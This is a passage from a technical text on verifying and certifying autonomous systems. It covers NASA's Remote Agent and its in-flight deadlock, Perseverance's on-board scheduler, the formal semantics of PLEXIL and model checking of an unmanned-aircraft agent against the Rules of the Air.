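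The term is also open to the objection that an aircraft examining itself isn't an independent body. Fisher and colleagues borrow it from manufacturers who declare that their own products conform to the rules, and they treat the system as acting on the manufacturer's behalf. A regulator could accept the arrangement as a kind of monitoring without accepting the term.

Engineers would at first write the monitors by hand from the safety case, because safety cases are long, informal documents and automatic extraction is likely to be extremely complex. Fisher and colleagues leave open whether safety cases contain enough detail for this, and whether the monitors would fit the processes that regulators require. They also suggest model checking the whole system against an environment in which any subsystem may fail at any moment. This would be valuable evidence, but somebody would still have to list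 the subsystems and the ways they fail, so the method still assumes a finite set of known hazards, an assumption they criticise in the same paper.

Self-certification seems most useful when conditions change gradually. An aircraft with a weakening battery, for example, can detect the trend and return home while its certificate still applies. Losing a motor over a town leaves no time for this. If the regulator certified the drone for flight on six motors, its safety monitor can immediately report that it is outside its certified limits, but the agent must then choose a landing plan that the certificate doesn't cover. The engineers can avoid this only by including flight on five motors in the original safety case, with its own energy figures and fallback.

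## Remote Agent: an on-board planner on a spacecraft

In May 1999, NASA tried out on-board planning with Remote Agent, a program that controlled the probe Deep Space 1 for parts of one week. A spacecraft cruising between planets is a good place to try this because it is too far away for people on the ground to help quickly, yet it can usually wait an hour for a new plan, whereas a drone that loses a motor over a town has a few minutes at most. Nobody was on board Deep Space 1, so Remote Agent didn't need the kind of certificate an aircraft needs. Its developers did have to convince the mission's managers, who were preparing for an encounter with an asteroid that July.

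Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) describe the design, tests and flight in *Remote Agent Experiment*. They are frank about what went wrong, including faults that the tests missed.

### Goals, timelines and constraints

Controllers normally command a spacecraft with a list of timed instructions, but Remote Agent took goals instead. Its only goals in this experiment were to work out the probe's orbit for an hour each day and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The planner had to choose the actions that would achieve them. Its domain model specified that working out the orbit requires pictures of certain asteroids, so the planner got a list of asteroids from the navigation software and added the turns needed to point the camera at them.

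The planner represented a plan as a set of parallel timelines, one for each feature of the spacecraft that can change, such as its attitude (the direction it points in) or the state of its engine. Each timeline consists of *tokens*, and a token is a stretch of time during which the feature has one value. The domain model attaches constraints to each type of token. A thrusting token, for example, must have an engine-standby token immediately before and after it, must fall within a period when the probe points in a constant direction, and uses 2,416 watts. A fragment of a legal plan looks like this:

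```
attitude | turn |     point along the thrust direction     | turn |
engine   |    standby    |   thrust (2,416 W)   |     standby     |
```

The planner started with an incomplete plan that contained only the goals and the current state. It then added tokens and constraints, using rules of thumb to guide its choices, until every token's constraints were satisfied. When it reached a dead end, it backtracked to its most recent choice and tried another. The plans for Deep Space 1 had 15 to 25 executable activities and 90 to 134 constraints. Each took 50 to 90 minutes to compute on about a quarter of the probe's processor.

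For a new mission, engineers would write a new domain model and new rules of thumb but keep the search program. Bernard and colleagues argue that this justifies expensive verification of the search program, because several missions can share the cost.

### From a failed step to a new plan

The executive broke each activity in the plan into commands. It ran many tasks at once, and each task locked the conditions it depended on, such as the camera being on. If a condition stopped holding, the executive interrupted the tasks that relied on it and tried to restore it. The developers wrote these procedures in ESL, an extension of the general-purpose language Lisp, rather than in a deliberately small plan language like NASA's later PLEXIL.

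A third component, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. Its model listed a few modes for each part of the spacecraft, such as on, off, stuck on and stuck off for a switch, and described how the part behaves in each. When the sensor readings didn't match what a command should have produced, Livingstone searched for the most likely combination of modes that would explain them. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a 1999 account from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, compares the task to deciding whether a car's engine warning light means a faulty engine or a faulty sensor.

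Almost every part also had a mode called "unknown", which was consistent with any behaviour. Livingstone could therefore diagnose a failed part even if no engineer had foreseen the failure. This answers the objection that certification assumes a complete list of hazards, but only for detection, because Livingstone had no model for working out how to repair an unknown fault.

The experimenters couldn't count on real failures during the flight, so they injected false sensor readings. One of the faults was a camera switch that seemed to be stuck on.

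1. The plan required the camera to be off, and the executive sent the command.
2. The readings showed that the camera was still on. Livingstone diagnosed the switch and recommended a recovery action, such as sending the command again.
3. After repeated attempts, Livingstone classed the switch as permanently stuck.
4. The executive discarded the rest of the plan, because later activities might have depended on the camera being off, and put the spacecraft into a standby state.
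5. It sent the planner the current state, including the stuck switch, and requested a new plan.
6. The planner returned a plan that left the camera on. The executive ended the standby and carried it out.

The executive and Livingstone repaired minor faults while the plan continued, without involving the planner. These repairs could still disrupt other activities in the plan. For example, the engine nozzle and the solar panels had separate steering mechanisms, but both communicated through one electronics board, so resetting the board to fix an engine fault also interrupted control of the panels.

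JPL reports that Remote Agent responded correctly to all four simulated faults during the flight. As a fallback, a single command from the ground or from the probe's older fault-protection software could shut Remote Agent down completely. The developers set Remote Agent's thresholds slightly lower than those of the older software so that it could try to fix a problem first.

### What the model checker found in 1997

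Two years before the flight, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center used the model checker SPIN to analyze part of the executive. Havelund, Lowry and Penix published the analysis in a software engineering journal as *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (2001). In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues compare that analysis with what later happened in space.

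The group chose the code that manages locks. Each lock goes into a table, and a database records which conditions hold on the spacecraft. A background program, the daemon, wakes whenever either changes and checks that they agree. The group reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp by hand to 500 lines in PROMELA, SPIN's modelling language, and included only a few tasks and conditions to keep the number of states manageable. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about a week. A typical run lasted between half a second and 20 seconds and explored 3,000 to 200,000 states.

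They checked two properties. One was that a task releases all its locks before it ends. The other was a formula in temporal logic:

□(property_broken → ◇ tasks_informed)

It means that whenever a locked condition breaks, the tasks that depend on it will eventually be informed, which in practice means terminated.

The work exposed five errors. One violated the rule about releasing locks, three violated the formula, and the fifth was a harmless inefficiency in which some code ran twice. (The paper's abstract calls all five concurrency errors, but its detailed account describes only the first four that way.) A concurrency error depends on the order in which the computer switches between tasks. In the lock-release error, for example, the daemon could interrupt a task that was about to release a lock, and the task would then end still holding it. The programmers had protected all the surrounding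 code against such an interruption, but not the release itself.

The Remote Agent programmers said they probably would not have found these errors otherwise. Every error found in the small model was also an error in the Lisp program. However, nobody had proved that the model preserved every error in the program, so finding no errors in the model would have been weaker evidence about the program than finding errors was.

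### The deadlock

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. At about seven the next morning, some 20 hours later, the team noticed that Remote Agent hadn't switched off the ion engine when the plan required. The spacecraft was healthy and most of Remote Agent was still running, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The team gathered what information it could and ended the run. By late afternoon it had found the cause.

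Two threads of the executive (parts of a program that run concurrently) were each waiting for a signal from the other. Thread A repeated a loop equivalent to this:

```
if seen == event1.count:
    wait for event1
seen = event1.count
signal event2
```

The counter went up each time event 1 occurred. Thread A compared it with the last value it had read to check whether the event had happened while the thread was busy, in which case it did not need to wait. Thread B did the reverse, waiting for event 2 and signalling event 1. The table shows the order of steps that led to the failure, with invented counter values.

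| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Event 1 counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares 7 with 7 and decides to wait | Is about to signal event 1 | 7 |
| 2 | Pauses before it starts waiting | Signals event 1, but no thread is waiting for it yet | 8 |
| 3 | Is still paused | Finds no new event 2 and starts waiting for it | 8 |
| 4 | Resumes and starts waiting for event 1 | Is still waiting | 8 |

Only thread B can signal event 1, and only thread A can signal event 2, so both wait forever. If B had sent its signal slightly earlier, A would have found 8 in the counter and carried on, and a slightly later signal would have woken A. The program fails only when B's signal arrives between A's comparison and the start of A's wait. A *critical section* fixes this by preventing the computer from switching threads between those two steps.

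The error did not appear during more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground. Testers don't control when the computer switches threads, and the timing in space was slightly different. A model checker tries every possible order of the threads' steps, however unlikely.

The team quickly wrote a patch, but the mission's managers refused to send it because it had had too little testing. They understood the existing error better than they understood the effects of the patch. Since the deadlock was unlikely to recur, they allowed a new six-hour run on the Friday with the faulty code, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did. Remote Agent achieved the remaining objectives. A message about the engine never reached Remote Agent, so its record of the engine's state became wrong, but this did no harm.

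### An error the group had seen before

On the same Friday, the Ames group began an experiment to see whether model checking could have found the error. They had the source code but didn't know where the fault was, only that it involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. Some of them read the code, extracted about 700 suspicious lines and passed them to colleagues without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning the colleagues had written a small model in Java. A tool called Java PathFinder translated it into PROMELA, and SPIN reported the deadlock.

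Members of both teams had recognised the pattern. In 1997, analysis with SPIN had found that the daemon could miss a broken condition on the spacecraft if the signal arrived after the daemon had checked its event counters and found nothing new, but before it was asleep. The group had recommended putting the check and the wait in a critical section. The code that failed in flight had the same flaw in another part of the executive.

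The weekend experiment therefore shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a well-informed suspicion. It is weaker evidence that model checking would have found the error by searching the whole executive, because people had narrowed the search first.

Checking the whole executive in 1997 would not have caught the fault, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis had ended. The group had also set out to evaluate the method and had no mandate to verify Remote Agent. Its result applied only to the part of the program it analyzed, as that part stood then. Repeating the analysis after each change would have covered the later code, but few projects would do that at 12 person-weeks per model.

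An easier remedy might have been to change the language. If ESL had offered a single operation that compares the counter and then waits, with no interruption possible between the two steps, and had forbidden programmers to write the steps separately, the same error could not have appeared in any later ESL program. The group instead recommended repairing that piece of code.

### Testing the planner

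The SPIN model contained no timelines, asteroids or power limits, so checking it could not show whether the plans were good. For example, one constraint in the planner's domain model forbade taking pictures while the engine was thrusting. If an engineer had left it out, the planner could have scheduled both activities at once, and the executive could have locked the right conditions, carried out both activities and released every lock. Both properties that SPIN checked would have held, but the pictures might still have been useless. The reverse happened in flight, when the plan correctly included switching off the engine but the executive failed to do it.

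The team tested the planner by running it through a batch of 269 tests that varied the initial state, the goals and parameters such as the length of turns, and repeated the batch for each of six releases. The planner accounted for 233 of the project's 580 problem reports. About 45 per cent of those concerned the domain model, and fewer than 10 per cent concerned the search program.

Many new planner problems appeared in the last four months, after the formal tests had ended. In most of them the planner worked correctly but couldn't find a plan within the time allowed. Bernard and colleagues attribute this partly to the tests, which had assumed that turns last at most 20 minutes, when real turns could take more than an hour. The mission had also compressed the scenario from six days to two, which removed the slack between activities and forced the planner to backtrack more.

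The tests also covered combinations of only two parameters at a time, but one failure depended on three: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next period for taking pictures, and the length of a turn. Pairwise testing can miss most three-way combinations. With three parameters of ten values each, 100 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values but only a tenth of the 1,000 triples.

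By then it was too late to rebuild the test suite, so the team concentrated on when the planner might have to replan. A fault could require a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. Engineers used their knowledge of the model to find 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near and between these moments. The tests revealed two more bugs. From the results, the team estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 per cent of possible starting times, or about 14 minutes of the two days. The team wrote procedures for that case. This was a clever way to choose tests, but it depended on the engineers finding all the important moments by hand.

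During the flight, the planner backtracked far more on its first plan than it had in a rehearsal the day before. The team was alarmed until it discovered that the probe's file of asteroid goals differed from the one on the ground. The planner had solved the problem correctly, but nobody had tested it on that problem. Bernard and colleagues argue that this was acceptable because tests had covered how the planner handles each individual picture, and that confidence in complex behaviour can be built from confidence in its parts. Their own test results are good evidence against this, because the late failures came from combinations of parameters. The report also names unexpected interactions between parts of the model as the main difficulty in validating it.

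### The planner on Perseverance

A later planner, CASPER, ran on board the satellites EO-1 and IPEX. Its developers tested it with typical, extreme and random parameter values. The most thoroughly documented recent case is the Perseverance rover on Mars, which has scheduled its own activities since 5 October 2023.

Earlier Mars rovers followed a sequence with fixed times for activities, naps and heating. Operators had to allow generous margins because they couldn't predict temperatures or durations exactly. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities took, on average, 28 per cent less time than planned.

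Operators still choose Perseverance's activities and specify when each may start, which others it depends on and how far the battery may run down. Within these limits, the on-board planner decides when each activity starts, when the rover sleeps and wakes, and when to heat its motors and instruments. It makes a new schedule when something finishes early, runs late or fails, and it can run optional activities if there is energy to spare. The planner therefore has much less freedom than Remote Agent's planner had.

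Perseverance's planner also uses a much simpler method than Remote Agent's. It takes the activities in order of priority, puts each at a time that satisfies the constraints, and never moves it afterwards. Suppose an observation could start at 10 or 12 o'clock, a drive could start only at 10, and the rover can't do both at once. If the observation has higher priority and the planner puts it at 10, the drive can't be scheduled. Remote Agent's planner could have backtracked and moved the observation to 12. Perseverance's planner doesn't backtrack because it shares a 133-megahertz processor with the rest of the flight software.

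The simpler method's running time is also much easier to predict. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) gives a formula for it whose highest power is the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the activities multiplies the time by about eight at most. The running time of a backtracking search can grow exponentially. The developers replaced one numerical calculation with a table lookup so that this step would always finish, and they argued that the whole scheduler terminates because each part works on a bounded input. They also rejected a feature that would have adapted the timing of rescheduling, because the gains didn't justify the extra software and testing.

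In the main test campaign, engineers checked 154 requirements through 32 groups of tests. Most of the tests examined one capability at a time, such as sharing heat between neighbouring activities. Others used plans that Perseverance had already carried out on Mars, converted to the new format. The engineers used a software simulation that ran six times faster than real time, and used hardware when they needed more realism. After rehearsals with a nearly identical rover on Earth, the team ran three short trials on Mars between May and July 2023. More than 150 staff took training before routine use began.

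Chien reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols (Martian days). It had run 10,688 scheduling cycles, about 16 per sol, and the rover had driven 17.4 kilometres and taken eight rock cores under the planner's control. Few anomalies occurred, and none forced the operators to return to the old method. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96 per cent of the optional activities succeeded.

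These figures don't measure the rover's ability to plan its own routes, which it does with a separate program called AutoNav. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* that AutoNav evaluated 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres driven in the rover's first Martian year. The earlier figures are also unrelated to the test drive that JPL planned with Anthropic's language model Claude, which *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* describes.

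Chien works at the laboratory that built the planner, so this isn't an independent assessment, but the record is long and the counts are specific. If the sols were independent trials, 656 of them without an anomaly serious enough to force a return to the old method would give 95 per cent confidence that such anomalies occur less than about once in 220 sols. That bound is low enough for a rover that can usually stop and wait for instructions, but it is far above aviation's limit for catastrophic failures.

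## PLEXIL: a simple language for executing plans

Remote Agent's executive, written in an extension of Lisp, deadlocked in flight because of thread timing. A few years later, NASA and its partners designed the Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL), a much smaller language in which the outcome should depend only on the plan and on events outside the executive.

In *Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL)*, Estlin, Jónsson and colleagues (2006) wanted to separate executives from planners. Each executive usually depended on a particular planner, which made both hard to reuse. If planners wrote their plans in one common language, a single executive could run them all. They meant to try this with two different planners. CASPER, the satellite planner, makes fixed plans and repairs them quickly on board, while PICO works on the ground and makes long plans with branches for contingencies.

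PLEXIL had to be small partly because executives often run on computers with little power, according to Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu's *A Formal Analysis Framework for PLEXIL* (2007), which studies the language's semantics (the exact rules for what each plan does). A small language also makes it more practical to prove facts about all its plans at once.

### Nodes and their conditions

A PLEXIL plan is a tree of *nodes*. A list node groups other nodes, which all become active together. At the ends of the branches, an assignment node sets a variable, a command node sends a command to the vehicle, an update node reports to the planner, and an empty node does nothing but can carry conditions. A library call runs another plan as if it were the only child of a list node.

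The core language has no statements for "do this, then that" or "if". Programmers get the same effect by attaching conditions to nodes. The full language, Extended PLEXIL, does offer such statements, and a translator turns them into core nodes before execution. The PLEXIL group's *PLEXIL Semantics* (2021) gives these conditions and defaults:

| Condition | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start | true | When true, a waiting node begins |
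| Skip | false | When true, a waiting node finishes without running |
| Pre | true | If false at the start, the node fails without acting |
| Invariant | true | If it becomes false during execution, the node aborts and fails |
| Exit | false | If it becomes true during execution, the node aborts as "interrupted" |
| End | depends on node type | When true, the node ends |
| Post | true | If false at the end, the node fails, though it has already acted |
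| Repeat | false | When true, the node goes back to waiting |

The drone's final descent could be one command node:

```
Node Descend {
  Start:     FlyToYard.status == FINISHED;
  Pre:       LookupNow(BatteryWh) >= 4;
  Invariant: LookupOnChange(YardClear) == true;
  Command:   descend();
}
```

A node is always in one of seven states. `Descend` is *inactive* until its parent starts and then *waiting* until `FlyToYard` has finished. It is *executing* while the drone comes down. When the command completes, the node moves to *iteration ended*, then back to waiting if its repeat condition is true or to *finished* if not. If a lorry drives into the yard, the invariant becomes false, the executive aborts the command, and the node stays in *failing* until the flight software acknowledges the abort. The remaining state, *finishing*, is for list nodes whose children are still completing their work.

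A condition can also have the value Unknown, for example when a sensor returns no reading. In the 2007 rules, a node whose precondition is Unknown fails. The 2021 text lets a node start if its precondition "is not False", which would include Unknown. This may only be loose wording, but the choice of rule determines whether a drone with a broken battery gauge starts its descent, and neither descending nor staying up is obviously safe.

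### Five relations

Dowek and colleagues define execution as five relations, each built on the one before. They write Γ for the executive's stored copy of the outside readings, and π for the current state of all the nodes and local variables.

1. The *atomic* relation covers a single node. One of its rules, for instance, turns a waiting node into an executing one if its start condition and precondition are both true in Γ and π.
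2. The *micro* relation lets every node that can take an atomic step take it at the same moment, with all of them reading the old values.
3. The *quiescence* relation repeats micro steps until no node can change any further.
4. The *macro* relation replaces Γ with fresh readings if an event has occurred, then runs a quiescence cycle.
5. The *execution* relation is a series of *n* macro steps.

The 2021 document uses the same names but nests the steps differently. In it, a macro step ends whenever an assignment runs or a command has to be sent, and one quiescence cycle can contain several macro steps. An engineer applying the published proofs to the current manual has to account for this difference.

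Simultaneous steps let nodes swap the values of shared variables. In *A Formal Interactive Verification Environment for the Plan Execution Interchange Language*, Rocha, Cadavid and colleagues give a plan with *x* = 1 and *y* = 2, in which one node assigns *y* to *x* and another assigns *x* to *y*. Both nodes read before either writes, so the values swap and their sum stays at 3. Most programming languages would run the first assignment before the second, leaving both variables at 2.

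### Two nodes that write to one variable

Simultaneous steps cause a conflict when two nodes write to the same variable. Suppose that one node picks a landing site from a map and another picks one from the camera:

```
Node ChooseSite {
  int site = 0;
  List: {
    Node Map {
      Start: LookupOnChange(MotorFailed) == true;
      Priority: 2;
      Assignment: site := 1;     (the gravel yard)
    }
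    Node Camera {
      Start: LookupOnChange(MotorFailed) == true;
      Priority: 1;
      Assignment: site := 2;     (the field)
    }
  }
}
```

Dowek and colleagues settle such conflicts by priority. Only the update from the node with the higher priority counts, and if the priorities are equal, neither does. Dowek, Muñoz and Rocha (2010), in *Rewriting Logic Semantics of a Plan Execution Language*, give a more exact definition. Applied to a rule that treats a node and the variable it writes as one unit, it says that when two units overlap, only the one with the higher priority changes in that micro step. After the motor fails, the plan then runs as follows:

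| Micro step | Map | Camera | site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | waiting | waiting | 0 |
| 1 | executing | executing | 0 |
| 2 | iteration ended | executing | 1 |
| 3 | finished | iteration ended | 2 |
| 4 | finished | finished | 2 |

`Map` wins the conflict in step 2. But `Camera` is still executing in step 3, when no other node conflicts with it, so it can write then. Taken literally, the definition makes priority decide which node writes first, so the lower-priority node's value is the one left at the end. The drone heads for the field, which it can't reach on five motors. With equal priorities, neither node could write, and both would stay in the executing state until something interrupted them.

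The informal wording could also mean that the executive permanently discards `Camera`'s write, and then the drone would go to the gravel yard. Both readings are deterministic, but the drone goes to a different place under each. A careful programmer would avoid the ambiguity by letting `Camera` start only if `Map` has failed.

### What determinism covers

The *PLEXIL User's Guide* describes the language as "deterministic given the same sequence of events from the external world". The 2007 theorem makes this precise. Let Σ₀, Σ₁, Σ₂, … be the outside readings at successive macro steps. If a plan that starts in state π can reach both (Γ′, π′) and (Γ″, π″) after *n* macro steps, then Γ′ = Γ″ and π′ = π″.

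The proof starts from the atomic rules, of which there were 38 in 2007 and 42 by 2010. The rules are ranked so that at most one can apply to a node at any time. Because of this, and because priorities settle the conflicts, each micro step has only one possible result, and so does any series of micro steps.

Engineers can record the readings during a flight, replay them in a simulator and watch the plan do exactly what it did before. This would have helped with Remote Agent, whose deadlock never appeared in ground testing. PLEXIL nodes can still deadlock, for example if two nodes each wait for the other to finish, but they will do so every time the plan runs with the same readings.

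The theorem cannot predict a flight, because nobody knows the readings in advance. The sequence also depends on when the executive takes its readings. On a slower computer, the same drone in the same weather might read its battery a moment later, find it just below a threshold and follow a different branch. The PLEXIL group also warns that when several nodes are ready in one quiescence cycle, their order of execution is unspecified, and advises programmers to specify the order in the plan if it matters. If two commands can reach the hardware in either order, the hardware may respond differently depending on the order, which would change later readings.

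### Proofs, and the flaws they missed

Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu checked their theorems in PVS, a proof assistant, using 172 lemmas. Besides determinism, they proved that once a plan has finished responding to an event, it does not change until another event occurs. They also proved a form of *compositionality*, meaning that two plans that share no names behave the same when run together as when run separately.

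Compositionality would help a certifier who has to judge plans that a drone assembles from stored parts, but it holds only if the test for whether an event has occurred does not depend on which plan is running. The real executive used a shortcut that first checked whether the changed readings appeared in the plan. *A Formal Analysis Framework for PLEXIL* reports that this shortcut does not obviously meet the condition. The theorem also assumes the same outside readings in both cases. Two plans with no names in common could still give the same drone conflicting commands, such as to climb and to descend.

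PVS could prove properties of the rules but couldn't run a plan, so Dowek, Muñoz and Rocha rewrote the rules in about 1,000 lines for Maude, a logic engine that can execute them. Maude normally applies rules one at a time, so they had it collect the changes from every node and apply them together at the end of each micro step.

Running example plans exposed two flaws in the language's design. One version of the assignment rules let assignments take effect one after another instead of together, which could spoil the exchange of *x* and *y*. The other flaw made some plans loop forever because certain conditions were not specified in enough detail. The designers adopted corrections for both. *Rewriting Logic Semantics of a Plan Execution Language* notes that both flaws were compatible with every theorem proven earlier, since a plan that loops forever in the same way each time is still deterministic.

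Rocha and colleagues then built PLEXIL5, a graphical tool that uses Maude to run and model-check individual plans. A user can enter a property in temporal logic, or press a button to check the invariants, preconditions or postconditions already in the plan. Because the language is deterministic, a plan's execution can branch only where outside readings differ, so the model checker doesn't have to explore every possible thread order.

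Their main example is a 252-line model of a driver approaching a traffic light with cruise control. The car must not be moving at the junction when the light is red. Three yes-or-no choices vary: whether another car merges, whether the driver speeds up to stay ahead of it, and whether the driver rolls to a stop instead of braking. Of the eight combinations, only the one with three yeses fails. The driver accelerates past the merging car, sees the yellow light and lifts off the pedal, but the cruise control is still on and holds the speed for one more step. The driver then brakes too late. A condition requiring the cruise control to be off before the car rolls to a stop fixes the plan.

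This finding is convincing because each action is reasonable in isolation, but it depends on a simplified world with four possible speeds and a car, driver and traffic light that all advance in step. PLEXIL5 didn't support arrays, update nodes or resource limits, and Rocha and colleagues left its performance on medium and large plans for later study.

In *Analysis and Testing of PLEXIL Plans* (2014), Biatek, Whalen and colleagues translated plans into Java and analyzed them with Symbolic PathFinder, a relative of the tool that the Ames group had used on the Remote Agent deadlock. Symbolic PathFinder runs a program with symbols in place of inputs, collects the conditions that lead down each path, and solves them to find an input that takes that path. If a node starts only when the battery holds less than 4 watt-hours and the height is above 30 metres, the tool can produce a test with 3 watt-hours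 and 31 metres. The paper reports two more bugs in the semantics. The definition of "if/then/else" in the extended language could make a plan deadlock, and a flaw in the core language could crash the executive.

Two rounds of work after the original proofs each found two errors in PLEXIL, even though its designers had kept the language small for clarity. Such errors would probably be harder to find in a larger language, which is a fair argument for small ones. The errors also show that a certifier should ask which properties the proofs cover, not only whether proofs exist.

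The language has changed since then, too. In the 2010 rules, an aborted assignment left its variable Unknown, but in the PLEXIL group's *Node State Diagrams* it restores the previous value. Version 6 no longer checks the exit condition of a waiting node, as version 4 did. The newest publication listed in NASA's *Formal Semantics of PLEXIL* dates from 2012. To use the proofs as certification evidence, engineers would have to re-run them on the current rules, which the layered structure should make easier.

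### A correct execution of a bad plan

If the executive implements the semantics correctly, a plan will do what the semantics prescribes. The proofs cover the rules of the language, not the executive's code. Engineers can compare the executive with the Maude interpreter on many plans, but this is testing rather than proof, so a certifier would still need evidence about the program that flies.

The plan may also be wrong. The `Descend` node above has a fault that is easy to overlook. It starts when `FlyToYard` has finished, but in PLEXIL a failed node also counts as finished, and a separate variable records whether it succeeded. If the flight to the yard fails halfway while the battery is sufficient and the yard is clear, every condition holds, so `Descend` starts at once and the drone comes down on whatever is below it. The executive has run the plan correctly, and a replay would reproduce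 the crash. The start condition should also have required `FlyToYard.outcome == SUCCESS`.

A model checker could find this fault if someone had written down the property "the drone never descends outside the yard" and modelled the drone's position. It could not find a wrong energy figure in the planner's domain model, because the plan doesn't contain that figure.

### How simple is it?

PLEXIL has few kinds of node, but Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu point out that it is computationally complete, meaning it can express any computation. A classic result shows that a machine with two unlimited counters can compute anything a computer can, provided it can add one, subtract one, test for zero and choose its next instruction. In PLEXIL, integer variables can serve as the counters, start conditions as the tests and repeat conditions as the loop.

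No program can therefore decide for every PLEXIL plan whether it will end, or whether a particular node will ever run. Real computers limit the size of integers, which makes these questions decidable in principle, but two 32-bit variables have 2⁶⁴ combinations of values. A checker that examined a million combinations a second would need more than 580,000 years to examine them all.

The danger is greatest inside a quiescence cycle. Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu give a plan that adds one to *x* and repeats while *x* is at least zero. Its first cycle never ends. The executive finishes processing one event before starting the next, so a report of a failed motor would wait in the queue indefinitely. The 2006 design had an outcome for nodes in an infinite loop, but no executive could recognise every such loop, and the 2021 list of outcomes no longer includes it.

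One remedy is to change the semantics. The 2007 study considers running only one micro step per macro step, or limiting how often a node may repeat within a cycle. Both options preserve determinism and guarantee that every macro step ends. However, the next event may then arrive before the plan has finished responding to the last one. The PLEXIL team debated this choice intensively.

Another approach is to restrict the plans. If every repeat condition had a fixed maximum and every integer a declared range, every quiescence cycle would end, and engineers could calculate its maximum length. Three nested loops of at most ten repeats each would run the innermost node at most 1,000 times. Small ranges also make model checking easier. The six main variables in the cruise control example have about 156,000 combinations, which a computer can search easily. These limits seem to constrain the planner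 only slightly, since "drive until stuck" can become "drive until stuck, for at most 500 metres".

A rule that only one of several concurrent nodes may write to a variable would remove the conflict between `Map` and `Camera`. PLEXIL already has part of what this rule needs, since a node can declare which of its parent's variables it may only read and which it may also write, as the PLEXIL group's *PLEXIL Reference* describes. A checker could compare these declarations quickly, even on board for a plan the planner has just computed.

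Limiting how long a command can take is harder. An exit condition can abort a command after ten seconds, but the node then waits for the vehicle to acknowledge the abort. If the vehicle's software has stopped responding, the node never finishes. A guarantee that a plan ends therefore needs an assumption about the hardware as well as restrictions on the language.

### Where PLEXIL has run

NASA has used PLEXIL on robotic rovers and a prototype Mars drill, and in demonstrations of automation that might later serve the International Space Station. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes demonstrations aboard the station, but these used a different executive, Timeliner.

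The most detailed recent case is a prototype manager for Gateway, a space station that NASA planned to build near the Moon. In *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management*, Aaseng, Do and colleagues (2023) simulated the loss of the main engine before an important manoeuvre. The backup engines need an hour for a burn that takes the main engine four minutes, so the planner had to move many other activities. The prototype replanned correctly in all seven scenarios.

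The designers deliberately gave PLEXIL a small part in this. The system tries a repair up to three times before declaring a fault permanent. They could have written this as a loop in PLEXIL, but they put it in a separate mission manager so that all fault messages went to one place and the plans stayed simple. The mission manager also decides when to replan and sets up the planner's problem. Aaseng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no declarative description of how it does this. Using the mission manager made the plans easier to verify, but it moved much of the difficult decision-making into a component without PLEXIL's formal semantics. NASA passed planning, execution and fault-recovery technology of this kind to the team that was designing Gateway's real manager.

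Work on drones addressed certification most directly. *Overview of the PLEXIL Plan Execution Technology and its Applications* (Dalal, 2019) describes the Autonomy Operating System, a feasibility study in which PLEXIL plans encoded pilots' procedures, including what to do when communication fails. The study examined whether the system could become an open standard for "verifiable, certifiable" flight software, using a simulated landing approach as its example. Dalal also lists ICAROUS among the systems that use PLEXIL. ICAROUS is a NASA software architecture that helps drones avoid other aircraft and stay inside geofences (Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues, *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operation of Unmanned Systems*).

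None of these projects seems to have submitted PLEXIL, or a plan written in it, to an aviation regulator for approval. Both the Autonomy Operating System and the Gateway prototype ran on NASA's Core Flight System, a reusable framework for flight software. In 2021, two NASA centres were working to certify that framework to the agency's Class A standard for use on Gateway. That certification would not cover the executive or its plans.

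## Agent programs for unmanned aircraft, checked before flight

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to decide when to taxi, turn away from other traffic or divert. A group centred on the University of Liverpool wrote these decisions as a BDI agent and, before any flight, used a model checker to find out whether the agent decides as a competent pilot would. PLEXIL's designers, by contrast, kept their language small and left most of the difficult decisions to a planner.

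### Three rules and 44 plans

In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, selected three rules from the British Rules of the Air, which run to about 15,000 words. Two aircraft that approach each other head-on must both turn right. An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. An aircraft must not taxi without permission. With B for "the agent believes", the rules become:

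1. □(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right))
2. □((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) → ¬B direction(right))
3. □(B taxiing → B taxiClearanceGiven)

These were easy cases, as the group avoided rules that mention specific heights or distances. Some of the rules depend implicitly on ideas such as likelihood or the other pilot's intention. Even in these cases, the single belief `toldOtherwise` stands for ground signals, the traffic pattern and a controller's instructions.

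The group wanted rules that might conflict. The first two do when an aircraft near an aerodrome meets another head-on, because one requires it to turn right and the other requires it to turn left. In a simpler version of the model, written for SPIN, the second formula made an exception for approaching aircraft. The version above has no exception, yet the agent satisfied all three formulas. This is possible only if the agent never holds all the relevant beliefs at once, because it would then have to both believe and not believe that its direction is to the right. The situation could easily arise in flight, so the result depends on how the program records it.

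The group wrote the agent in Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification. A Gwendolen plan has the same three parts as an AgentSpeak plan: an event, a guard and a list of "deeds". One of this agent's 44 plans deals with an aircraft ahead. Its event is a new goal to handle an approaching object, and its guard requires the agent to believe that it is in normal flight. Its central deeds delete the old direction and record a new one:

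```
lock, -direction(D), +direction(right), unlock
```

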